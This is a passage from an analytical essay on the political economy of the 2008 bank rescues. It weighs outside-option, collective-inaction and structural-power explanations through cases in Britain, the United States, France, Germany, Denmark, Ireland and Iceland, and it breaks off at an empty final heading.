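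Barclays followed HSBC in staying out of state ownership, though less comfortably, since it had to raise more than £10 billion, much of it from private investors. But HSBC had already refused, so the government could no longer have a scheme that covered every large bank. HSBC's outside option may therefore have protected Barclays, whose own was weaker. Barclays might also have been able to refuse without HSBC, in which case income abroad mattered less than the theory implies.

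HSBC's refusal could have changed the British scheme only if the government had wanted to make it compulsory. The public record does not settle whether it did. HM Treasury's *Treasury statement on financial support to the banking industry* (2008) described banks raising capital through their own actions or, "where requested", with the government's help, but it came out after HSBC had declined. The remaining evidence is the interviews with officials, who might like to say, looking back on an expensive rescue, that they had wanted something better. The threat of court action makes their account more believable, since a bank has little reason to threaten a lawsuit over an offer it is free to ignore.

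### Deutsche Bank and Crédit Mutuel

Germany also failed to bring its strongest large bank into a common scheme. In early October the government gathered bankers and their associations to draw up a national plan. The bankers agreed reluctantly and insisted that taking capital must be voluntary. Shortly afterwards Josef Ackermann, the head of Deutsche Bank, declared that he would be ashamed to take public money, though Woll (2016) notes in *Politics in the Interest of Capital* that he had taken part in the negotiations. After that, taking capital from the German fund marked a bank as weak, and the government ended up taking over banks that were collapsing.

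Deutsche Bank earned only 27% of its income in Germany, so Culpepper and Reinke can explain Ackermann's confidence in the same way as HSBC's. Woll puts more weight on the divisions among German banks, which had separate associations for commercial, savings and mutual banks and felt little solidarity. Both explanations predict a refusal, so a single refusal cannot show which is right.

In France all the major banks accepted capital together, on conditions they had agreed with the government. One of them was Crédit Mutuel, a cooperative bank whose business was overwhelmingly French. Under Culpepper and Reinke's theory, it had little choice because it could not have offset the loss of official goodwill by earning more abroad. But French bankers also talked to one another and to their regulators every day, so the government may have needed less leverage there than elsewhere.

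### A state's leverage is the bank's need for its market

States and large banks depend on each other, so a state's leverage over a bank comes from the bank's need for that state's market. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, writes that the largest American banks depend on the "benign neglect" of the American authorities.

A bank's bargaining power in a country therefore may not match its importance there. American officials could not let Wells Fargo collapse, yet it had very little room to refuse them because it had nowhere else to make money. HSBC had bargaining power in Britain because Britain was a fairly small part of its business, not because it was unusually important to the British economy.

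On this view, a bank's nationality matters less than where it does business. Culpepper cites Patrick Emmenegger's research on Swiss banking secrecy as an example of how one state can discipline firms. A foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States has something to lose there. By the same reasoning, HSBC might have found it much harder to defy the authorities in its main Asian markets than to defy the British Treasury.

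Reinke's doctoral thesis, *The politics of bank bailouts* (2014), concludes more broadly that governments can use banks' dependence on the domestic market to make them bear the costs of a crisis, and that only highly international banks can resist this. Reinke adds that "bailouts are not for sale". That goes too far for the smaller American banks, where Duchin and Sosyura found that political connections improved an applicant's chances, but it is more plausible for the largest banks. Reinke also finds that crises move power from legislatures to the head of government, because lawmakers tend to defer when they face a large threat and have little time. This probably helped Paulson, who could make his threat alongside the regulators who would have to carry it out.

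Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without the Structure*, objects to the approach of explaining differences between countries. All these governments put public money at risk to save their banks, and a theory of why the terms differed does not explain why they all did so. The objection is fair, because Culpepper and Reinke begin with governments that have already decided to act, but it does not make their answer about the terms wrong.

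### Price, law and health as other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that American banks may have accepted because their government's money was cheap, while HSBC may have refused because Britain's was expensive. A cheap offer lowers C in the inequality, so a bank may accept even if the regulator has no leverage. Jester and colleagues' account supports this reading. They say the Treasury kept the rate low, let banks continue paying dividends and chose non-voting shares partly to attract healthy banks. A government sure that it could compel banks to accept would not have needed to offer such generous terms.

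The timing in Britain suggests that price was not the only factor, because HSBC turned the capital down on 8 October, five days before the government published the detailed terms. Officials may have mentioned figures to it privately. Price alone also doesn't easily explain Wells Fargo's reaction, since Kovacevich objected even though the money was cheap. American officials probably combined attractive terms with a threat in reserve, since the line about the regulator in the talking points was addressed to banks that did not find the offer "appealing". The terms alone may have been enough for most of the nine banks.

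Differences in the law explain less than one might think. As Jester and colleagues acknowledge, the American Treasury had no legal power to force an investment on a bank, even after Congress passed the rescue law. Regulators could require a bank to hold more capital, though, and because almost nobody was buying bank shares, that came close to requiring it to take the government's money. British regulators also demanded more capital, but HSBC had its own and Barclays found investors.

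The idea of an outside option is weak because it combines two different advantages. Income abroad protects a bank from punishment, while spare cash or willing investors let it meet the regulator's demand without the state's help. HSBC had both, so we cannot tell from its case which mattered more. The designers of the American scheme had considered matching whatever banks raised privately, but dropped the idea because they thought even the strongest banks could not raise money by selling shares. That was not entirely true, since Goldman Sachs had recently secured $5 billion from Warren Buffett and raised another $5 billion from the public, and Morgan Stanley had secured about $9 billion from a Japanese bank. If American officials had offered the choice that British banks had, some of the nine American banks might have taken it.

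The other obvious explanation for HSBC's refusal is that the bank was healthy enough not to need the money. In June 2008 its main capital ratio was 8.8%, and it had lent out only 90% of what its customers had deposited, so it did not rely on the wholesale loans that RBS lost access to. HSBC (2008) reported that profit in the third quarter was higher than a year earlier. In January 2009, HSBC (2009) said that it could not envisage circumstances in which it would need capital from the British government.

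Culpepper and Reinke reply that JP Morgan and Wells Fargo were also healthy, yet still accepted. On their view, health explains why a bank wants to refuse, but a bank needs income abroad to refuse successfully. The comparison is reasonable but inexact, because Wells Fargo was taking over Wachovia, a large bank in serious trouble, and may have had more use for $25 billion than its chairman admitted. Good health may help a bank to refuse, but Barclays needed a great deal of new capital and still avoided taking it from the state, helped by willing investors and a government that had stopped insisting.

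### A small number of cases

The evidence is thin because it comes from only four countries and rests mostly on two banks, HSBC and Wells Fargo. They differed in much more than their dependence on the home market. HSBC faced a British regulator and Wells Fargo an American one. They received different offers at different prices, and only Wells Fargo had to answer in an afternoon with its rivals in the room. A better test would compare two equally healthy banks in the same country, one earning mostly at home and the other mostly abroad, but none of the four countries has a pair that closely fits.

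The theory predicts little about banks that earned about half their income at home, such as BNP Paribas, which earned 47% of its income in France and accepted the terms. With the invented figures used earlier, refusing would have cost such a bank $4.7 billion and accepting $5 billion, so it should have refused. If accepting had cost $4 billion, it should have accepted. Nobody has measured these costs well enough to say which of these banks should have refused, so the theory could have explained either decision equally well after the fact. It is much more informative about banks at the extremes, such as Wells Fargo and HSBC.

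France also provides evidence that dependence on the home market only partly explains whether banks could refuse terms. Woll reports that in 2009 the healthier French banks decided they did not need more state aid and refused a second collective recapitalisation. The share of their income from France can hardly have changed much in a few months. But the panic had eased, so the capital was worth less to them, and the government had a weaker case for insisting they take it.

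## The view that banks gained by not acting together

Woll (2014) argues in *The Power of Inaction* that banks can get more out of government in a banking crisis by not organising, whereas most accounts of lobbying assume that an industry gains when its firms organise. Once banks organise, the government has someone to negotiate with and can ask them to pay part of the bill. Otherwise it has to act alone. Woll calls this advantage the power of collective inaction, where "collective inaction" means an industry's failure or refusal to organise its own contribution to a rescue.

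In 2008, governments would have liked a rescue more like the one in 1998, when the New York Fed brought together private firms to take over Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund. Only some governments got their banks to contribute.

### A game of chicken

Woll's explanation starts with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Suppose rescuing the banking system costs €10 billion, and a collapse would cost the banks and the state €100 billion each. The table uses these invented figures to show each side's gain or loss in billions of euros.

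| | State pays | State waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Banks pay** | Banks −5, state −5 | Banks −10, state 0 |
| **Banks wait** | Banks 0, state −10 | Banks −100, state −100 |

If the banks expect the state to pay, they should wait, because they lose nothing instead of €5 billion. If they expect the state to wait, they should pay the whole €10 billion, since a collapse would cost them ten times as much. The state faces the same choice about the banks, so we cannot tell from the figures alone who will give way.

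That changes once everyone knows that the government cannot accept a collapse. If the banks hold back, the government will pay €10 billion rather than lose €100 billion, whatever ministers say beforehand. The banks can therefore ignore the column in which the state waits. Their choice is then between losing €5 billion and losing nothing, so they wait and the state pays for everything.

The banks would also suffer in a collapse, but their threat to wait is more credible than the government's because a government can commit money with one decision, while an industry consists of many firms, none of which can promise what the others will do. If ten equal banks had to find €5 billion, each would owe €500 million, and each would prefer the other nine to pay. Jensen (2016), in *Comment on The Power of Inaction by Cornelia Woll*, points out that one way to win at chicken is to convince the other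 driver that you have no control over your car. Banks that have never acted together can truthfully say that they have no control over what the industry does. Woll told Farrell (2014), in *Bailing out banks is not a lucrative business*, that such banks can argue particularly easily that they cannot find a joint solution in the middle of a crisis.

Some banks do cooperate, however. According to Reinke's (2016) summary in *The Power of Banks and Governments*, Woll expects this when each bank believes the others will contribute, the industry has been through a crisis before, and the banks can easily talk to one another.

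### France and Germany

Woll tests the argument on pairs of similar countries. France and Germany both relied heavily on banks to finance companies, and both governments asked their banks to help design a rescue. The main difference was that six banks provided about 80% of French bank lending, while German banking was split among many institutions of different kinds.

Woll (2014), in *Bank Rescue Schemes in Continental Europe*, describes how the French banks set up a joint lending company, the Société de Financement de l'Economie Française. The banks owned 66%, and the state owned 34% and could veto decisions that affected its interests. The company pooled assets that the banks handed over as collateral and issued bonds with a state guarantee. This gave the banks cash when investors would not have lent to them individually. One participant recalled that they had aimed to issue €10–15 billion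 of bonds and ended up issuing more than €70 billion.

The banks had good reason to leave the scheme quickly, since they could then stop paying for the guarantee and get their collateral back. The company stopped issuing bonds in late 2009. Woll thinks joint schemes save public money partly because of such incentives, and partly because banks watch each other and can recognise a rival's false claims sooner than officials can.

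A separate company, wholly owned by the state, put €10.5 billion of capital into the six banks. Even Crédit Mutuel, which was healthy, took part after it "got its arm twisted", according to one of Woll's interviewees. In return, the banks promised to increase lending by 3–4%. One bank executive said the bankers had worked out that figure themselves in three hours of phone calls.

The French state guaranteed the bonds and supplied all the new capital for the banks' rescue. The banks contributed collateral and ran the lending company, but they did not pay for the rescue in cash. France's national auditors later thought the conditions were too favourable to the banks.

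In Germany, divisions between types of bank made it harder for them to act together. As Woll told Farrell, the public savings banks were unwilling to insure deposits at the big commercial banks, whose foreign dealings they saw as gambling. Banks did help with the early rescues. In July 2007 they covered 30% of a €3.5 billion package for IKB, a lender to industry, and a public development bank covered the rest.

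The German government also tried waiting. When the property lender Hypo Real Estate was collapsing in September 2008, the finance ministry brought the private banks together, then stayed out of the talks for two and a half days. A government representative later said officials had wanted to get as much as possible from the banks before anyone asked the state for money. Jensen considers this a partial success, because the banks and the European Central Bank provided all the funding and the state gave only guarantees.

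The success did not last. By the end of 2008 support for Hypo Real Estate had reached about €100 billion, far more than the banks could afford. The government created a voluntary public fund open to any financial institution, but accepting capital became a sign of weakness after Deutsche Bank publicly distanced itself from the plan. In October 2009 Hypo Real Estate became the first bank the Federal Republic had nationalised.

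### Denmark and Ireland

Denmark and Ireland were small, open economies with housing bubbles and banks that borrowed heavily abroad. Denmark had been through the Nordic banking crisis of the 1990s. In 1994 it set up a public guarantee fund for depositors and investors, which became a private fund run by the industry in 2007. When Roskilde Bank failed in 2008, the fund and the central bank took it over together.

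This soon used up the fund's money, but in September 2008 the government and the Danish Bankers Association built the national rescue around the fund's organisation. Banks agreed to pay into the fund, which guaranteed all deposits without limit, and the state promised to step in if the money ran out. Denmark wound up about a dozen institutions between 2008 and 2012, and the banks' contributions covered some of the cost. The Danish scheme fits the idea of burden-sharing better than the French one does.

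In Ireland, neither the government nor the industry attempted a joint rescue. Banks approached officials alone or in pairs. The government considered having Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Bank lend to Anglo Irish Bank but dropped the idea. In recorded phone calls, Anglo Irish executives said help from other Irish banks would do more harm than good, because investors would not see it as a sound commercial decision. Anglo Irish also gave the government false figures, which Woll thinks rival bankers might have exposed.

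Irish bankers and politicians were about as well connected as their Danish counterparts, so close ties within a small elite evidently do not guarantee cooperation. Denmark had the advantage of an existing fund with agreed rules.

### What the rescues had cost by 2011

The table shows Woll's figures for the four countries. The public commitment is the amount the state initially put at risk, including guarantees it might never have to honour.

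| | Main arrangement | Public commitment, share of annual output | Net result for the state by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Joint lending company and joint recapitalisation | 18% | +€2.4 billion (0.1% of output) |
| Denmark | Industry fund with state backing | 256% | +€0.72 billion (0.3%) |
| Germany | Voluntary public fund | 25% | −€16.56 billion (0.7%) |
| Ireland | Entirely public scheme | 328% | −€35.72 billion (22.3%) |

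In both pairs, the country whose banks cooperated made a small profit and the other made a loss. The contrast between Denmark and Ireland is especially striking because each state had promised more than twice its annual output.

But the table does not show how much of the difference came from cooperation. Woll writes that it would be "heroic" to link the costs to the design of the schemes alone, since some countries' banks had made much worse investments than others. About two-thirds of German banks' write-downs by September 2008 were at public or partly public banks, so the German state would have faced large losses as an owner even if private banks had cooperated. Irish banks that needed rescuing could hardly have raised €35.72 billion for a common fund.

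Moutot (2016), in *Power of Inaction or Ability to Learn in Action within a Political Process?*, objects that the direct cost to the budget is too narrow a measure of success. Moutot also considers growth and investment, and on that basis ranks the United States first and Germany second, with France the slowest to recover. These measures are closer to what citizens care about, but they are a poor test of Woll's theory because growth depends on much besides the bank rescue. Moutot also argues that inaction may reflect ignorance instead of power. That seems to describe Ireland, where officials did not know how large the banks' losses were.

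Jensen explains the whole pattern more simply. Countries organised joint rescues when their largest banks were in trouble, as in France and Denmark, and failed to do so when a leading bank was secure, as in Germany. There are too few cases to tell whether a history of cooperation also mattered. Ireland is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since its two largest banks also asked for help. Jensen replies that these two banks were mainly short of cash, while the worst losses were at smaller lenders, so the large banks had little reason to share those losses.

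### Were the banks unable to cooperate, or unwilling?

Reinke, who developed the outside-option theory with Culpepper, made four objections to Woll's book in a 2016 journal symposium. The most important is that costly rescues resulted from healthy banks being unwilling to cooperate, which Woll mistakes for being unable to. A healthy bank stands to lose part of its future profits if the state becomes a shareholder, so it has a reason to block any scheme that includes every bank. On this view, a single strong bank, Deutsche Bank, deliberately obstructed cooperation, and the divisions within the German industry were secondary.

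The German evidence fits this quite well, but it does not rule out Woll's explanation, because the savings banks also had their own reasons for refusing to help. Woll's definition covers both possibilities, since she describes the German industry as "unwilling and unable" to support itself. The distinction matters more for deciding what a government should do next time. If banks cannot coordinate, regular meetings and a standing fund might be enough, but if they are unwilling, they have to be compelled. Germany compelled them in 2010, when it passed a law making banks pay a levy towards future rescues.

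Reinke also doubts that a well-organised industry would be any more generous, since banks that can coordinate could just as easily agree to refuse. Woll draws on research showing that people often contribute to a common good when social norms support it, but Reinke thinks this is unlikely to be true of bankers who had recently been rigging interest rates. However, banks can also cooperate out of self-interest. French bank chiefs met every month and each had reason to contribute because they would need one another's goodwill again.

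Woll says that a government facing uncooperative banks can impose a harsh solution, as Britain did. Another objection, from Reinke, is that Woll does not explain when this is possible or why other governments did not do the same. This is a real gap, since by Reinke's count four of the six governments in the book faced such banks.

Finally, Reinke argues that chicken is the wrong game. After Lehman's collapse, governments and banks were bargaining over the terms of a rescue, including which banks would take capital and at what price, and no longer over whether there would be one. Reinke prefers to compare this to poker, where the stronger hand wins. This argument is persuasive about prices, because a game in which the players only choose between paying and waiting cannot explain why the dividend was 5% in one country and 12% in another. It is less damaging to Woll's account of who paid, since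 the banks' incentive to wait is strongest when everyone takes a rescue for granted.

In her reply, *A Rejoinder by the Author* (2016), Woll accepts that the game has limits as a guide to what happened, but insists that it does take account of governments' strategies. She rejects Jensen's view that the health of the leading banks alone explains all six cases, though she concedes that legal and institutional differences add to the explanation. In her introduction to the debate, *A Symposium on Financial Power* (2016), she says she never meant cooperation to be the only explanation of the final costs. A state that acts alone can still do well if the economy recovers quickly or it earns a return on its shares.

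Jensen would instead change the game by having the state pay banks to join a rescue. In a general crisis banks lack the money to save the system alone, so the state has to pay something whatever they do. But a joint rescue may also be cheaper overall. Suppose it costs €6 billion, split equally between the state and the banks, instead of the €10 billion the state would pay alone. The state then saves €7 billion, while the banks lose €3 billion compared with waiting. If the state gives the banks €4 billion to join, both gain. Jensen thinks the American government did roughly this when it offered capital at a low price.

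### Did American banks refuse to act together?

The two theories also rest on conflicting accounts of what happened in the United States and Britain. Woll writes that the American government insisted on a collective contribution but the industry refused to organise one. Culpepper and Reinke emphasise that all nine banks took the government's capital in October 2008.

These statements are partly about different events. Woll's main example of refusal is the weekend before Lehman's bankruptcy, when Paulson called the heads of the major banks together and told them there would be no public money. Yet according to Jensen, Paulson and Geithner write in their memoirs that the banks were willing to share the risk on some of Lehman's worst assets. The rescue still needed a buyer, and no buyer would go ahead without a government guarantee. Alistair Darling, then Britain's Chancellor, says he blocked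 a purchase by Barclays partly because the American government refused to provide one. That weekend, 11 international banks also agreed to set up a $70 billion pool to lend to one another.

Paulson and Geithner had an interest in showing that they had done all they could, but the detail about the banks does not help them do so, because it makes the government's refusal look more damaging. This detail suggests that the banks were more ready to act together than Woll allows.

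In October the nine banks acted together in that they all accepted capital, but they did not organise the scheme or pay for it. Whether this was collective action depends on the definition. Woll lists accepting mandatory recapitalisation as one form of it and gives the American programme as an example. By that standard the United States belongs in the same group as France, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that the industry refused to organise. Jensen's description of the American rescue as "semi-coordinated" seems about right.

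### What did Britain want?

The disagreement is sharper over Britain. Woll says the government did not push for a collective response, and she told Farrell that it imposed its own solution without much consultation. Culpepper and Reinke say the government wanted to recapitalise the whole industry until HSBC refused.

Both accounts could be partly right, because a government can want a stake in every bank without asking the banks to design or finance a joint scheme. The official documents contain no sign that the government asked the industry to pay for a common rescue, which supports Woll. But they cannot rule out an earlier plan to put public money into every bank. The main evidence for that plan is still Culpepper and Reinke's interviews.

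The 12% that Britain charged, which Woll cites, does not settle the matter either. Britain announced its terms on 13 October, the same day that the nine American bankers heard their 5% offer, and not days later as Woll suggests. The timing therefore doesn't show that Britain deliberately rejected the American approach. HSBC had already turned down the capital, so the British government knew by then that it was setting a price mainly for banks that had no alternative.

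## Whether dependence works by itself or through officials' beliefs

Access to officials, outside options and collective inaction may each help to explain why the rescue terms differed, but none of them explains why so many governments felt they had to rescue their banks. The usual answer is that governments depended on the banks, but scholars disagree about how that dependence takes effect. It may hurt a government that acts against the banks' interests whatever ministers believe, or it may hold ministers back mainly because they expect to be hurt. A government that ignores a real danger will do great damage, but one that fears a danger that does not exist may pay for a rescue or drop a regulation unnecessarily.

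### Limits on policy, and choices within them

Nobody has to organise the automatic recoil that Lindblom described. One company decides that a new factory no longer looks worthwhile, an investor decides that money would be safer abroad, and many such decisions together harm the economy. Lindblom, who set out his theory in *Politics and Markets* (1977), compared the market to a prison because politicians cannot escape these effects.

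Yet businesses often lose political battles, and *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015) notes that older theories of this kind struggled to explain why. Lindblom's answer was that these battles concern secondary matters, such as tax rates and the details of regulation. Governments and businesses rarely argue about whether companies should be privately owned or free to run themselves. Lindblom thought business leaders feel under siege because they notice only the arguments they are having. He called these arguments "a fight on the edge of a battlefield" that business had mostly captured long ago. This answer makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders can call almost any defeat secondary after the event.

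Kalaitzake defends Lindblom by distinguishing the limits on policy, which rule options out before anyone debates them, from the choice among the options that remain. In October 2008 the British government could choose between ordinary and preference shares, set the dividend and decide who would run RBS, but it did not seriously consider letting the bank close. Kalaitzake therefore objects to the focus on differences between countries. He notes that governments often went ahead with bailouts despite public opposition and almost always protected the banks' creditors, and he regards most national differences in the terms as small by comparison.

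Calling the differences between countries "small" is debatable, since by Woll's figures the Irish state had lost 22% of a year's output by 2011 while France had made a little money. The similarity between countries is also weaker evidence than it seems for the view that dependence works by itself. Governments may have acted alike because they faced the same limit, or because their officials had all just watched Lehman fail and drawn the same conclusion.

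Lehman is better evidence, because the panic after its bankruptcy soon led the American government to resume rescuing firms. This fits Kalaitzake's expectation that a government that oversteps a real limit will retreat when markets react badly. But one bankruptcy in the middle of a panic cannot show what would have happened after a calmer or better-prepared failure.

The theory also has to explain how governments know where the limits are. Kalaitzake argues that policies favourable to finance persist because they make investors less likely to move their money elsewhere. But governments cannot know in advance which policy would set off a flight of capital, and a mistake could do great damage. They therefore adopt rules that keep the riskiest options off the agenda, such as balanced budgets and 2% inflation targets. If so, a government's own estimate of the limit, plus a margin for safety,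 constrains it from day to day, and even the view that dependence works automatically needs some account of what officials believe.

### Three phases of British capital regulation

In *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*, Bell and Hindmoor (2017) accept that Britain depends on its banks for credit, but argue that a bank's threat to lend less works only if officials believe it. Their evidence is the long dispute over how much capital British banks should hold to absorb losses.

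Banks' capital shrank relative to their assets in the first phase, which ended with the crisis. British banks in the nineteenth century typically had capital worth about 30% of their assets. The average was 5.5% by the late 1970s and 2.5% just before 2008. The last figure is below the National Audit Office's range for large banks, which suggests that the two sources count capital differently. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, contributed to the decline by setting minimum capital against risk-weighted assets. A bank counts assets that regulators consider safe at less than their full value, so it needs less capital to hold them. Executives also had a reason to prefer less capital, because their bonuses often depended on the return on shareholders' money. A profit of £1 billion is a 25% return on £4 billion of that money but only 12.5% on £8 billion. Officials mostly assumed that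 banks could manage their own risks.

After the crash hardly anyone defended such low capital levels, but the banks argued that raising them quickly would stop the recovery. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group, forecast that raising capital levels by 2% would cut output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and destroy nine million jobs. Angela Knight, who ran the British Bankers' Association, said that banks could not both hold more capital and lend the same amount. Ministers repeated the argument, and George Osborne, who became Chancellor that year, worried about "the stability of the graveyard". Capital rules became stricter in this second phase under a new agreement, Basel III, but after heavy lobbying the banks had until 2019 to comply in full.

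The third phase began around 2011, when Bank of England officials attacked the claim about lending directly. They said the banks were describing capital as if it were cash set aside, when it is a source of funds. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets, funded by £96 billion of debt and £4 billion of capital, and a regulator wants it to double its capital. The bank can sell £4 billion of new shares and use the money to repay £4 billion of debt. It then has £8 billion of capital and the same loans as before.

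The banks' better argument was that shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do, so replacing debt with shares raises a bank's costs and therefore its interest rates. The Bank's economists replied that bank debt was cheap partly because lenders expected the state to repay them in a crisis, and that bank shares were expensive partly because having so little capital made them so risky. By this reasoning, some of the cost that banks complained about was the loss of a public subsidy.

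The policy changed a good deal. In 2013 regulators told British banks to find another £27 billion of capital. Their main capital ratio rose from 7% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2011 to over 11% by 2015, about two percentage points above the Basel III benchmark. According to Bell and Hindmoor, the banks stopped telling official inquiries that higher capital requirements would reduce lending.

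This is good evidence that beliefs matter, because Britain's dependence on its banks had hardly changed. Bank loans still funded a clear majority of business investment, and ministers still wanted London to be a global financial centre. But other things had changed besides beliefs. In 2011 the government set up the Financial Policy Committee inside the Bank of England, with a clear mandate and considerable independence from ministers. A scandal over the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, then kept the public angry with bankers in 2012. Bell and Hindmoor treat both as part of the explanation and admit that their effects are hard to separate from those of the change in ideas.

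Officials may have discovered that the limit was further away than the banks claimed, so the case also does not show that they can remove a real limit by ceasing to believe in it. Confirming this explanation would require showing that the new rules did little harm to lending, which Bell and Hindmoor do not measure. Between 2008 and 2015 British banks raised nearly £100 billion of new capital, but they also disposed of £1.4 trillion of assets, most notably trading assets rather than loans to ordinary businesses. The banks' warning was therefore probably exaggerated, though perhaps not baseless.

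Other threats may still have had some effect. When HSBC and Standard Chartered objected to a special levy on banks, they again talked about moving abroad. In 2015 Osborne cut the levy, but he also added a tax on bank profits and left the capital rules unchanged.

### What a state needs its banks for

Massoc (2021), in *Banks' Structural Power and States' Choices Over What Structurally Matters*, argues that states choose which of a bank's functions to treat as indispensable. Both sides of the debate over dependence usually assume that states need banks because banks lend. But governments went on protecting Europe's largest banks after they had moved heavily into trading and other market business, though there was little evidence that this produced more credit for companies. Massoc argues that finance ministries valued these banks for their global reach.

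The Iran sanctions show why a ministry might care about the international reach of its country's banks. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, it threatened to fine European banks that kept dealing with Iran and to cut off their access to dollars. European governments wanted to preserve the deal but had no banks strong enough to work around the American threat. A bank with large operations abroad can therefore look like a tool of foreign policy, or at least a mark of national standing.

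To test the idea, Massoc counted key words in French, Spanish and German parliamentary debates about banks between 2010 and 2020. Massoc treated words such as "competitiveness" and "sovereignty" as signs of concern with global standing, and words such as "credit" and "investment" as signs of concern with lending. The table gives key words per 100 interventions, calculated from the published counts.

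| | Global standing: members of parliament | Global standing: ministers | Lending: members of parliament | Lending: ministers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.8 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Spain | 3.0 | 13.5 | 21.1 | 36.9 |
| Germany | 2.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 9.9 |

Ministers in all three countries brought up global standing far more often than other members of parliament did, whichever party they belonged to. French and German ministers mentioned standing and lending about equally, and Spanish ministers mentioned lending nearly three times as often as standing, so the figures do not show that ministers cared more about standing than about lending. The German figure for ministers also rests on only 18 key words, and what a minister says in a debate may not be the real reason for a policy.

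Bank taxes provide a firmer test, because the design of a tax has to favour one activity over another. After the crisis, the French and German finance ministries each drafted a special bank tax that was relatively gentle on trading. The French version used risk-weighted assets, which count a business loan more heavily than most bonds, so it taxed lending more than trading. France's weak parliament passed it easily. The German government had to bargain with the states, which wanted to protect local savings and cooperative banks and whose votes it needed in the upper house. So the final German law exempted banks with liabilities of up to €300 million and raised the cap on the tax from 15% to 20% of a bank's annual profit, an increase that fell mainly on large banks such as Deutsche Bank.

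So states have some choice about which kind of dependence to protect, and different parts of a government can choose differently. But none of this evidence comes from the 2008 rescues. The choice would probably have made little difference then, because a minister who cared only about small firms and one who cared only about national prestige would both have wanted to save RBS.

### Iceland lets its banks fail

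Iceland's three largest banks grew from about 100% of the country's annual output in 1998 to 900% in 2008, and all three collapsed within a week that October. *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Iceland* (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017) shows that the state rescued the banks' domestic business. Iceland is therefore only a partial counterexample to the claim that states must rescue their banks, although people often cite it as the country that let its banks go bust and was better off for it.

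Iceland's government had first tried the more conventional step of nationalising one of the banks. *Iceland* (2012), a review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of its emergency loan to the country, reports that this brief attempt revealed how bad the banks' problems were and contributed to a downgrade of the government's own credit rating. The IMF describes the banking system as "too big-to-save". Late on the evening of 6 October, parliament passed an Emergency Act, which Jónsson and Sigurgeirsson's *A Full Recovery* (2016) calls an attempt to cut the link between the banks and the state.

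The act moved depositors ahead of other creditors and gave the financial regulator sweeping powers over the banks. The regulator took over all three within days and split each in two. Each new bank received the Icelandic deposits, which the state guaranteed in full, and most of the Icelandic loans, at a large discount. The old banks kept the foreign business and most of the debts. The government put about 12% of annual output into the new banks, and the banks' services in Iceland never stopped.

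Depositors, including those abroad, eventually got everything back, although the British and Dutch governments argued with Iceland for years over who should pay. General creditors, such as the banks' bondholders, recovered about 29% of what they were owed, and shareholders lost everything.

Iceland's economy still suffered badly. According to the IMF, output fell by 10½% over 2009 and 2010 and domestic demand by 23%. The króna had lost more than half its value against the euro by the end of November 2008, when the government imposed capital controls to stop people moving money out of the country. It lifted them only shortly before Benediktsdóttir and colleagues wrote in 2017.

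The cost to taxpayers was smaller than people had feared. In 2012 the net cost was estimated at about 20% of annual output, but Benediktsdóttir and colleagues revised this to about 5%, partly because the government later obtained payments from the old banks' estates. They also compared lost output across countries, assuming the same underlying growth rate for each. Over three years Iceland lost the equivalent of 29% of a year's output, against 33% in Ireland, 12% in Britain and 11% in the United States. Iceland thus did no worse than Ireland, whose government had promised far more to its banks' creditors. This doesn't show that Iceland's policy was better, because Iceland also had its own currency, and the fall in the króna helped exports and tourism, whereas Ireland used the euro.

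Iceland's experience counts against the claim that governments must protect banks' creditors. The creditors of its banks lost €28.1 billion, about twice the country's annual output before the crisis, and the economy still recovered. But the government had little choice, because it could not have found that much money, certainly not in foreign currency. Its decision is therefore poor evidence that a state able to afford a rescue could safely have refused one.

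Iceland's government could not save its banks, but it still protected deposits, payments and domestic lending. The first document to outline the split, dated 30 September 2008, gave its purpose as keeping bank services going for Icelandic people and firms while limiting the state's risk from the foreign operations. If there was a real limit on what the state could let fail, it applied to those services, not to the companies or their creditors. Most governments in 2008 treated the services and the companies as inseparable, partly because they lacked a quick legal way to separate them.

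Larger countries might also have struggled to copy the method. Benediktsdóttir and colleagues point out that marking down one bank's loans by 60% would make investors distrust similar loans at banks that were still solvent. This risk was small in Iceland because nearly its whole banking system had already failed.

### How to tell a real limit from a believed one

Kalaitzake offers a simple way to sort the evidence, by comparing what officials feared with what investors did.

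| | Investors take their money out | Investors stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials fear this and make concessions** | Greece, 2009–12 | Austerity in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, 2009–10 |
| **Officials do not fear it and go ahead** | France, 1981 | British capital rules after 2011 |

Greece's dependence on investors limited its government whatever officials believed. The government cut spending to reassure investors, but interest rates on its ten-year bonds stayed between 10% and 35% for two years, and officials could not have brought the money back by changing their minds. Iceland was similar, since its government tried to support a bank and confidence collapsed anyway. France suffered a severe loss of investment when its new president, François Mitterrand, tried nationalisation, wealth taxes and wage increases in 1981. On the evidence so far, the threat was weak in Britain.

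Cases where officials make concessions and investors stay are the hardest to interpret, because the concessions may be why the investors stayed. Kalaitzake classes the austerity of 2009–10 as a self-inflicted wound because the three governments could already borrow very cheaply. Most of the bank rescues raise the same difficulty. Officials feared a collapse and paid to prevent it, and no collapse came, but the outcome would have been the same whether the rescue worked or was unnecessary.

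Better evidence would come from cases in which officials changed their minds while the economy's dependence stayed the same, as in Britain after 2011. Researchers could compare lending by banks that had to raise a lot of new capital with lending by those that had to raise little. If both groups lent at similar rates, the limit came mainly from officials' beliefs. Records of what officials told each other in private would also help, more than speeches would. Kalaitzake allows that a minister who wants to cut spending anyway may use the markets as an excuse, and private records could reveal that.

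For the bank rescues, the best evidence is what lenders and depositors did before the government announced anything. If they were already withdrawing their money, the danger was real and not just something officials believed. This was clearly the case at RBS and HBOS, since both were relying on secret loans from the Bank of England before the public knew of any rescue. That is strong evidence that the government had to keep them running, but not that it had to repay their bondholders in full.

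## Which government got the better deal

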